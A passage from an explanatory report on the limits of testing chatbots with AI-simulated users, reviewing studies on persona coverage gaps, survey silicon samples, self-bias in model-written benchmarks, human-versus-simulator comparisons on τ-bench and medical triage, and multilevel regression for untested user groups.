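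Even when a test transcript represents a user, the result can leave out that user's view if the grader applies somebody else's standard. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) extended an automated test pipeline from the AI company Anthropic to scenarios set in 12 countries. They asked 60 people, five per country, to label short transcripts for behaviours such as stereotyping and political bias. The transcripts raised 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether helping with a practical task endorses the delusion behind it. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of these questions. On one kind of stereotyping, the majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria saw a clear case of bias, while the others saw a partial case or none. Five people are too few to represent a country, but no single grading standard could have matched all 12 majorities.

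Scores from scenarios that named no country could also differ widely from the average across the 12 countries. On a ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias without a country, against an average of 2.7 with one. Kimi K2 showed the opposite pattern on covert sabotage, scoring 4.7 without a country and averaging 8.3 with one. Ayad and colleagues ran everything in English, so even this broader test omits people who would have written in Urdu, Tagalog or Hausa.

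### Which gaps reweighting can repair

These steps lead to three faults that need different treatment. A group of users may never appear, as 84-year-olds never do in PersonaFactory. It may appear too rarely, as people with low digital fluency probably do. Or it may appear under the right label but behave differently from the real group, like customers labeled terse who write long messages.

Reweighting repairs only underrepresentation. It could give people with low digital fluency their proper share, but for the 84-year-olds there is nothing to multiply.

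Mislabelled users are more dangerous because the weighted table looks complete. In stratum C from the previous section, which makes up 10% of users, the chatbot fails 20% of the time. Suppose it fails 2% of the time for the half of C's users who write confidently and 38% of the time for the half who write hesitantly. Even with C weighted correctly, a generator that makes all of them write confidently will give C a failure rate of 2%, and the overall estimate will be 1.4% instead of the true 3.2%. If it makes them all write hesitantly instead, the overall estimate will be 5%.

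### When a small chance amounts to none

One might object that no stratum is entirely missing from a language model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and almost none of these probabilities is exactly zero, so it could in principle write a message from any user. Positivity would then hold, and the impossibility result of the previous section would not apply.

A raw language model gives every possible message some probability, but a generator built on it often does not. PersonaFactory's rewriting step uses top-p sampling, a common method, with a value of 0.95. At each word, the program keeps the most likely candidates that together hold 95% of the probability and discards the rest. A message that needs a discarded word has a probability of exactly zero under that prompt. If the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, the model always picks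 the most likely next word, so one prompt yields essentially one message.

Where the probability isn't zero, it can easily be as small as the 1 in 100,000 imagined in the previous section. Suppose a type of customer has five unusual features, such as mixing two languages or asking on behalf of a relative, and each feature appears independently in a tenth of the generator's output. All five then appear together in 1 draw in 100,000, so a set of 10,000 draws has about a 90% chance of containing no such customer. The tester would need about 300,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By the 3/n rule, certifying a failure rate below 5% for these customers requires 60 conversations without a failure, which would take about six million draws. Because their share of the test depends on the generator, these customers could make up 1% of the shop's business and still almost never appear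 in it.

A tester who knows about these customers can ask the model for them. Telling it to write as someone with those five features might raise the probability of generating such a customer from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1, which is a good reason to use personas. But this works only if the tester knows the group exists and the model can imitate it.

### Users that no log contains

The ability to request a specific kind of user is also the best argument for generators. Logs also exclude everyone who hasn't used the product yet. If the shop plans to open in Brazil, its logs contain no Brazilian customers, but a generator can write some before it opens. A generator can also combine attributes that have only appeared separately, such as deafness and a customs query. In PersonaFactory, only about a fifth of the personas are native English speakers, a mix that few companies' logs would match.

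Some evidence suggests that developers can widen a generator's range without filling it with impossible people. *Persona Generators* (2026) addresses the common worry that models produce the same few characters by optimising generators for variety. The best generator covered 62.9% of the human distribution, and 98% of its personas stayed within the bounds of the human data. A simpler method that gave the model only names kept 100% of its personas within those bounds by producing people close to the average. A tester who checks only that every persona is realistic would therefore choose the worse generator.

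Even so, more than a third of the human distribution had no persona near it, and the developers could measure this only because they had human data. The shop has no such data for Brazil. A generated Brazilian customer may well expose a fault worth fixing, such as a chatbot that rejects Brazilian postcodes. But to estimate a failure rate from generated customers, the shop would have to assume that they behave like real ones.

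### Matching the answers but not the people

Surveys offer a way to test that assumption because they record the answers of real people with known attributes. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gave language models a few demographic attributes, such as "female, in her thirties", and had them answer 100 survey questions as a person with those attributes. They used two surveys of people in the United States: the World Values Survey (WVS), on social, religious and political values, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), on voting and party loyalty. They generated 100 respondents for each of 730 attribute combinations in the WVS and 603 in ANES, and compared them with the real people who had the same attributes.

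The comparison treats each person's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two points is the average disagreement over all the questions. For each human respondent, Kumagae and Kaneko found the nearest generated respondent and recorded the distance. They then took the 95th percentile of those distances, written d₉₅(human → generated), so that the score reflects the people the generator represents worst while ignoring a few extreme outliers. They divided it by the same quantity among humans:

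respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human → generated) / d₉₅(human → human).

Suppose 95% of people have another real person within a distance of 0.20, but a generated respondent only within 0.25. The gap is the ratio of these distances, 1.25. A fresh sample of real people should have a gap of about 1, and it did when Kumagae and Kaneko tested one.

Reversing the direction gives a companion measure, which asks whether the generated respondents resemble anybody:

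off-support ratio = d₉₅(generated → human) / d₉₅(human → human).

A value above 1 means some generated respondents have combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. A value below 1 with a coverage gap above 1 means the generated respondents cluster around typical people and leave out atypical people.

| Source of respondents | WVS: coverage gap | WVS: off-support ratio | ANES: coverage gap | ANES: off-support ratio |
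|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Two-class model | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
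| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

Three of the rows are statistical baselines. "Independent answers" draws each answer separately from the human frequencies, so it can produce contradictory people, such as a devout atheist. The copula also reproduces correlations between pairs of questions, and the two-class model assumes two types of respondent. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted all three to the same people they scored them against, so the baselines show what is possible with real data and are not a fair comparison for the language models. Still, it is striking that all six language models covered people less well than "independent answers", which ignores how a person's answers relate to each other.

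Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the answer frequencies by adjusting each model's answers, question by question, to match those of real people with the same attributes. The coverage gap fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the WVS and between 1.18 and 1.23 on ANES, which is better than independent answers but worse than the copula. A tester who compared the calibrated answers with the human ones one question at a time would have found almost nothing wrong. The calibration also used human answers from every group, which testers do not have when a group is missing from their data.

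Generating more respondents narrowed the coverage gap slowly. With 10,000 generated respondents for every 100 people, three open-weight models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, while independent answers had reached 1.00. Larger models and longer prompts brought some scores slightly below the independent-answers baseline, but no language model in any setting beat the copula. These results come from American surveys, and a coverage gap of 1.27 can't be converted into a failure rate for a chatbot. They do show that a generator can produce the right number of women in their thirties and still fail to represent many real women of that age.

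In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a Dutch panel. They built personas from people's earlier survey answers and tested them against the same people's later answers. Accuracy was broadly stable across gender, age group and type of household but worst for people with rare patterns of answers, so a tester who checked accuracy only by demographic group would have missed the problem.

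### When the persona decides too much

Models probably leave people out partly because they greatly overestimate how well a demographic label predicts behaviour. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 if the group completely determines the answer. They tested four models on an American survey of social attitudes and on the WVS in 63 countries.

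On confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among Americans and up to about 67% in the model's answers. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. This is an extreme case. Excluding one model's largely unusable output, the median excess in variation explained across questions was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. But the models nearly always overstated the variation explained, and more capable models were no better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated it more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

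Exaggeration can make a tiny difference between groups look large. On whether government or individuals should provide for people, education groups in the World Values Survey differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the model's groups differed by 74. If a chatbot test exaggerated age differences in the same way, its customers over seventy might all be baffled by passwords, and none would be a retired lawyer who quotes consumer law. The tester might then report a large age gap in failures that doesn't exist among real customers, or miss the failures that the lawyer would have provoked.

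Running the same persona prompt repeatedly doesn't reproduce the differences among real people who fit the persona. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. They compared the variation that the persona explained with the total variation in human answers. The ratio was 0.19 for people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they ran the same persona twice, the answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with matching attributes. A hundred simulated conversations with one persona are therefore closer to a hundred conversations with one person than to a sample of people who share those attributes.

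Some results are more encouraging. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, asked four models to answer a European survey about attitudes to AI. Several ranked age and education groups in much the same order as the real answers did, and some also reproduced differences between countries. That could be enough for a company deciding which group to study first, but a model can rank groups correctly and still exaggerate the differences between them. The models were also given profiles of real respondents, so the study did not test whether a generator would produce the right mix of people.

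### Shared blind spots

A test that leaves out some users will understate the chatbot's failure rate if the chatbot serves those users worse than everyone else. There is reason to expect that it does. A generator rarely writes like people whose writing is scarce in its training data, and a chatbot trained on similar data has learned from few examples of how to answer them. The users most likely to be missing from the test would then also be the ones the chatbot serves worst.

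The clearest evidence comes from a case where the generator and the tested model are the same. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for a translation test, translated all the texts and graded the translations. Averaged over translations from four less widely used languages into English, each model ranked itself first. The paper measures self-bias as the average rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two gave it, so a negative number means the model favoured itself. For texts the models wrote in Bemba, a Zambian language, self-bias was −0.59 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT and −0.62 for Claude. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba, it was −0.15 for Gemini, 0.10 for GPT and 0.14 for Claude.

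Part of this bias came from the models' generous grading. When an independent metric replaced them as graders, the average bias across the four languages shrank from −0.26 to −0.12 for Gemini, from −0.29 to −0.24 for GPT and from −0.55 to −0.09 for Claude. The rest came from the test texts. In Bemba and Aymara, a South American language, each model reused a narrow set of phrases, and 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. Gemini also translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When Xu and colleagues asked a model to write a text together with its translation, it produced texts that it could translate more easily. A model that writes its own test texts in this way will tend to leave out those it can't translate well.

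Selecting the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the resulting bias, but for Gemini and GPT it was only about a third lower than with the least varied quarter. In a separate test on open-ended chat prompts, Xu and colleagues found little self-bias in English and Korean but much more in Bemba and Aymara. The problem may therefore matter less for a shop whose customers all write standard English than for one with Bemba-speaking customers in Zambia. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better Bemba.

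Using another company's model as the generator removes the advantage a model has on its own texts. It is less certain whether this also removes the blind spots, because Xu and colleagues measured how models rank one another, not which users they all fail. The limited evidence suggests that all the models share some gaps. In Bemba and Aymara, the texts of all three models had a less varied vocabulary than texts written by people. Xu and colleagues also tried three open-weight models as generators but dropped them because they could not write good enough test texts in the less widely used languages. Adding a second generator can therefore offset the first one's quirks, but it doesn't help in languages that both write poorly.

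## What changes when people replace simulated users

Most evidence for shared blind spots comes from comparing models with one another. A more direct test replaces the simulated user with a person and keeps the AI agent, the task and the scoring the same. If the agent then succeeds less often, by more than chance can explain, the simulated users were too easy to serve.

Two studies ran this test on τ-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer of a shop or airline by looking up and changing database records. A conversation counts as a success if the database ends in the required state and the agent has given the customer any information the task calls for.

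The simulated customer works from a short brief, such as an instruction to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. In the human version, a participant reads the same brief and types the customer's messages.

### Eighteen retail tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first checked how much the results depended on which model played the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, it succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company could therefore raise its score by almost nine points without improving its agent. The researchers could not tell whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the benchmark in its training data.

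To compare simulated users with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the user and the agent. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three tasks from each of the six groups. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each attempted four of these 18 tasks.

This design sets the overall success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks like close agreement. But overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculated the average size of the error, whatever its direction:

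mean gap = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here humanᵢ and simulatedᵢ are the success rates at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For US participants, the mean gap was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the overall rates. People completed 39.0% of the tasks that simulated customers completed 60% of the time, and 30.8% of the tasks that simulated customers never completed.

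The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose those tasks because all five simulated runs had failed, so people could only match or beat the simulated rate of 0%. If simulated customers would complete a task a fifth of the time in the long run, they would still have about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row. Their long-run success rate was therefore probably above 0% on some of the three hardest tasks.

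Even so, a shop can't assume the errors will cancel out. If most of its customers made requests like those at the 60% level, the simulated test would overstate the agent's success by about 21 points.

### The worst-served group was also the worst simulated

Among the US participants, Seshadri and colleagues compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. In the other three countries, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

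| Participants | Agent's success rate | Mean gap from simulated users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% of the time with AAVE speakers, although the older AAVE group had only 22 people. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the AAVE speakers were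 Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between those groups.

Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. A group whose success rate is 10.6 points below the simulated 50% must have a mean gap of roughly that size or more. Arithmetic does not explain the whole pattern, however, because the agent served Indian participants nearly as well as young speakers of Standard American English, but the simulated users predicted the Indian participants' results as badly as those of young AAVE speakers.

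A tester could easily miss this problem. Suppose that a tenth of a shop's customers speak AAVE, the rest speak Standard American English, and both groups fare as these participants did. The agent would fail in 50.5% of real conversations and the simulated test would predict 50%, so the simulator would look almost perfect. Yet the agent would fail AAVE speakers 60.6% of the time, over ten points more often than the test predicted. The prediction would therefore be least accurate for the group the agent fails most often. Reweighting would not help, because the simulated users had no dialect and the tester would have no AAVE group to weight.

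Seshadri and colleagues tried two changes to the simulator's instructions. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai cut the mean gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but equivalent changes widened the gap for Kenyans by 8.6 points and made almost no difference for Nigerians. Telling the simulator to be less polite narrowed the gap for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans and widened it for the other two groups. The researchers could tell which changes helped only because they had human results for each group, and a tester has no such results for a group missing from the human data.

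### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated users more broadly. In the study, 451 people held 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2, using 165 τ-bench tasks from the shop and the airline. Then 31 models played the same customers.

The human and simulated transcripts clearly differ. When the agent asked one customer for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. The conversation took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the participant. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help, and then told the agent to add three bags to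 a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

About 29% of the participants' messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Such differences can exist even when average message lengths are similar. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers averaged 13.4 words a message and US speakers of Standard American English averaged 12.6, but the simulated customers used polite phrases about twice as often.

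Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100, the average of six components:

- **Communication style:** how long, varied and polite the messages are.
- **Information pattern:** how much the customer reveals at a time, and how early.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer sounds unsure, asks questions or questions the agent.
- **Error reaction:** how often the customer shows frustration, makes accusations or tries another approach.
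- **Outcome calibration:** how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
- **Evaluative agreement:** how closely the simulator's answers to a survey after the conversation match people's answers.

For each behaviour in the first four components, the score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's politeness rate of 49.0%, against 15.3% for humans, would score about 48. These scores compare averages, so a simulator whose customers all behaved much alike could still score well.

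| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Evaluative agreement | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

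The "People" column compares one group of participants with another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0 against 92.7 for people.

As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people on outcome calibration but fell far short of them on everything else. Outcomes matter most for a certificate, but the other measures matter too, because a simulator that gets the right success rate from unrealistic conversations may not do so with a different agent. For example, an agent that handles full sentences well but fragments badly would score higher with this simulator than with customers.

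Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the behaviour directly by telling GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its politeness moved towards the human level, but it sounded unsure in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its success rates moved further from the human ones.

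### Were simulated users too easy or too hard?

The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones, and Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode". The agent succeeded less often with the four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following a complicated brief, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

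Simulated users were easier to serve overall in both studies, with success rates of 50% against 45.2% in the smaller one, although simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues had defined those tasks by five simulated failures, so simulation could not overestimate success on them. Zhou and colleagues reported an average over all tasks, and such tasks make up only part of it. A simulator can be too cooperative in general and still fail particular tasks that some people complete.

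The failures also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, often because the person had misunderstood something or followed only part of the brief. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn a good deal about the agent's mistakes but much less about how it copes with a confused customer. Some of the human failures may have occurred because participants took less care with shopping that wasn't their own, and a customer with a real order might be more careful.

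τ-bench's scores often disagreed with participants' own judgments. When τ-bench scored a conversation as a failure, participants judged it a success 70.6% of the time. They also judged a third of the conversations it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The comparison between people and simulators still holds because the same rule scored both, but the 63.6% figure is not the share of customers who got what they wanted.

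### Patients who leave things out

People and simulated users have more room to differ in a medical consultation than in a customer-service task. The patient has to decide what is relevant, whereas a customer-service brief tells the participant exactly what to ask for.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or whatever sources they would normally use at home.

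When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots' underlying models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing a course of action.

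Two problems in the transcripts may explain the human results. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those people supplied more later. People also often didn't use good suggestions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people included one in their final answers only about half as often.

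Simulated patients also varied too little. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Because results within each combination were so similar, the 300 conversations would count as little more than 30 independent ones after the correction for correlated cases.

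The simulation also did not identify which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated users' scores for choosing what to do only weakly predicted people's scores, and their scores for naming conditions did not predict people's scores at all. Bean and colleagues added the simulated arm after registering their plan for the human trial. They tried only one model as the patient, so other simulators might do better.

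A simulator can also misjudge what people do with an answer. In the Rel-A.I. study (2025), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues showed 50 people the opening words of an AI's answer, worded more or less confidently, and asked whether they would use the answer or look it up themselves. Wang and Hu (*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, 2026) gave the same 90 questions to open-weight models playing the user. When answers about college mathematics were worded confidently, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time, while Mistral Small, the most accurate model in the main comparison, did so 43.2% of the time. Across 15 such reliance rates, Mistral Small's average error was 22.5 percentage points.

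A company might care less about the rates than about how reliance differs between subjects, such as mathematics and law. Mistral Small's simulated users had an average error of 8.3 points on those differences, which is worse than the 4.6 points from assuming that subjects don't differ at all. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points. The study covers one small task, and none of its models is close to the current frontier.

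### Do newer simulators behave more like people?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may be better at serving and imitating people, so the exact gaps are probably out of date. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series, but the newest models they tested are also several generations old.

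In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested more recent models against logs of real ChatGPT conversations. Huang stopped conversations just after the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said. A simulator then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether that message and the real one each pushed back.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
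|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more when the chatbot disagreed with them, but the simulator GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether or not the chatbot disagreed. The other simulators did respond to disagreement. All the 2026 models pushed back too often overall, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed half of all challenges, though the Claude results come from only about 200 conversations. The size of Luna's error also depends on the judge, since one alternative judge found almost no difference between how Luna and real users responded to disagreement.

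When simulating users, GPT-6 Luna seemed to react mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back on 21.1% of the chatbot's challenges that a judge model rated correct and 48.8% of those rated incorrect. Real users pushed back on 19.3% and 23.8%, respectively. If a shop's chatbot wrongly says that an item can't be returned, a simulated customer like this will often object. If the chatbot then corrects itself, the test records a success, even though a real customer would have been more likely to accept the answer and lose the refund.

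Newer simulators also still write too much. *AutoSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing conversational search, reports that its starting model wrote 37.5 words per message, while real searchers wrote 12.8. Asking the model for short messages, or showing it real ones, improved the statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

### Limits of the human baseline

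The people in the τ-bench and medical experiments were also playing roles. They had no real parcel to return or headache to treat, and the researchers paid them to take part. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that someone told to book a flight never genuinely decides against it. Comparing simulators with role-players therefore can't show whether simulators lose interest as real customers do.

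Chen had records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in each of 374 conversations, Chen had Claude write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one. Claude imitated the eventual buyers well, but it made the people who never bought less resistant than they really were. For example, it had one customer ask the price when the real customer had written "Busy". Among people who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

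Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient removed nearly all of the average error. But it made the simulated buyers too reluctant, because the model still couldn't predict which customers would leave. Only one company's customers took part, and a language model classified the messages. If the result holds elsewhere, experiments with role-players understate the difference between simulated and real users, at least where customers can give up.

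Recruitment also leaves people out. Zhou and colleagues and Bean and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and Seshadri and colleagues used it in every country they studied except Nigeria. Someone who struggles with online forms is unlikely to be on Prolific. All of Seshadri and colleagues' participants said they were at least proficient in English. Zhou and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language. These gaps are the deterministic undercoverage of a web panel, and they probably exclude many of the customers whom a generator also misses.

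Quality checks can narrow the group further. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant had played the role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had considered acceptable. If those participants were confused in the way some customers are, discarding their conversations made the human baseline look more like a simulation.

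Human tests are also small. Zhou and colleagues' study included 495 conversations, which would be a large undertaking for most companies. Even if none had contained a failure, the 3/n rule would have set the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.6%, six times the 0.1% that the chatbot's maker hoped to certify. These experiments mostly measured whether people completed their tasks. They were far too small to show whether simulated users provoke rare failures, such as disclosing another customer's address, as often as real users do.

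### What simulators got right

Simulated users did best at comparing models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot and rank them, then had GPT-4o talk to and rank the same versions using each person's profile. Averaged over everyone, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as people did, and the strength of their preferences had a 0.98 correlation with people's. A high correlation is easier to achieve with only four versions to rank. When the simulated users instead judged transcripts of the human conversations, the correlation was 0.99, but the order of the top two versions was reversed.

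The simulated users were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer. They picked that person's favourite in 32.3% of trials after holding their own conversations and in 40.1% after reading the human ones, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings agreed with their top choice 68.8% of the time, so there was plenty of room to do better. A company choosing between two chatbots might accept this because it needs only the overall ranking, but a company that wants to know how a chatbot treats one kind of customer could not.

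Several simulators came close to the human level of outcome calibration on τ-bench, and Chen's simulated buyers behaved much like real ones. Because simulated tests are quick and repeatable, Zhou and colleagues recommend using them to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

Repeating the evaluation with people is necessary even for rankings. *PRISM-X* compared only versions of Meta's Llama models, and a simulator may treat agents from different developers less evenly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made simulated users give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four published methods for checking simulators detected the bias.

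## Estimating behaviour in an absent stratum with a model

Post-stratification fails when a cell is empty, but statisticians routinely estimate empty cells by other methods. Pollsters publish figures, often accurate ones, for small districts where they interviewed nobody. By the same reasoning, the chatbot's maker should be able to estimate how the chatbot treats Portuguese speakers who want refunds, even without testing it on any.

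The maker can use a statistical model to estimate how the AI treats untested users. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether those users differ from tested ones in the way the statistical model assumes, and results from tested users can't show whether they do.

### Borrowing from neighbouring cells

The usual method is *multilevel regression and post-stratification*, which *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) credits to Gelman and Little (1997). The analyst fits a regression that predicts the average outcome in each cell from the cell's attributes, then weights the predictions by population share. This differs from ordinary post-stratification only in using predicted averages instead of observed ones, so an empty cell no longer causes a division by zero.

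Suppose the maker sorts conversations by language and purpose, and has tested three of the four combinations.

| Cell | Share of users | Test conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, late parcel | 50% | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| English, refund | 30% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Portuguese, late parcel | 12% | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Portuguese, refund | 8% | 0 | none observed | unknown |

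Logistic regression, the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes, models the odds of failure, which are failures divided by successes. Its simplest version assumes that switching from parcels to refunds multiplies these odds by the same factor in every language. In English the odds rise from 15/1,485 to 40/960, a factor of about 4.1. The odds for Portuguese parcel queries are 15/485, or 0.031. Multiplying them by the same factor gives odds of 0.128 for Portuguese refund queries, or a failure rate of 11.3%. Using that rate for the empty cell gives an overall failure rate of 3.0%.

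The maker could instead assume that refunds add the same number of percentage points in every language. They add three in English, so the model would predict 6% for Portuguese refunds and 2.5% overall. Both models reproduce the three tested cells exactly, so the maker cannot use the data to choose between them. Both would be badly wrong if the chatbot had learned an outdated refund policy from a Portuguese web page and quoted it in nine conversations out of ten.

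The confidence interval doesn't reveal this problem, because it is calculated on the assumption that the two effects multiply and reflects only uncertainty about their sizes. For the logistic prediction, it runs from about 5.5% to 22%. With ten times as many conversations in the three tested cells and the same failure rates, it would narrow to between 9% and 14%. It would then exclude the other model's prediction of 6%, even though nobody would yet have tested a Portuguese refund.

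The "multilevel" part matters when there are many languages, some with little data. The model treats the language effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. If the chatbot fails in two of ten Polish conversations, the model moves the estimate for Polish from 20% towards the rates for the other languages. This usually improves estimates for cells with little data.

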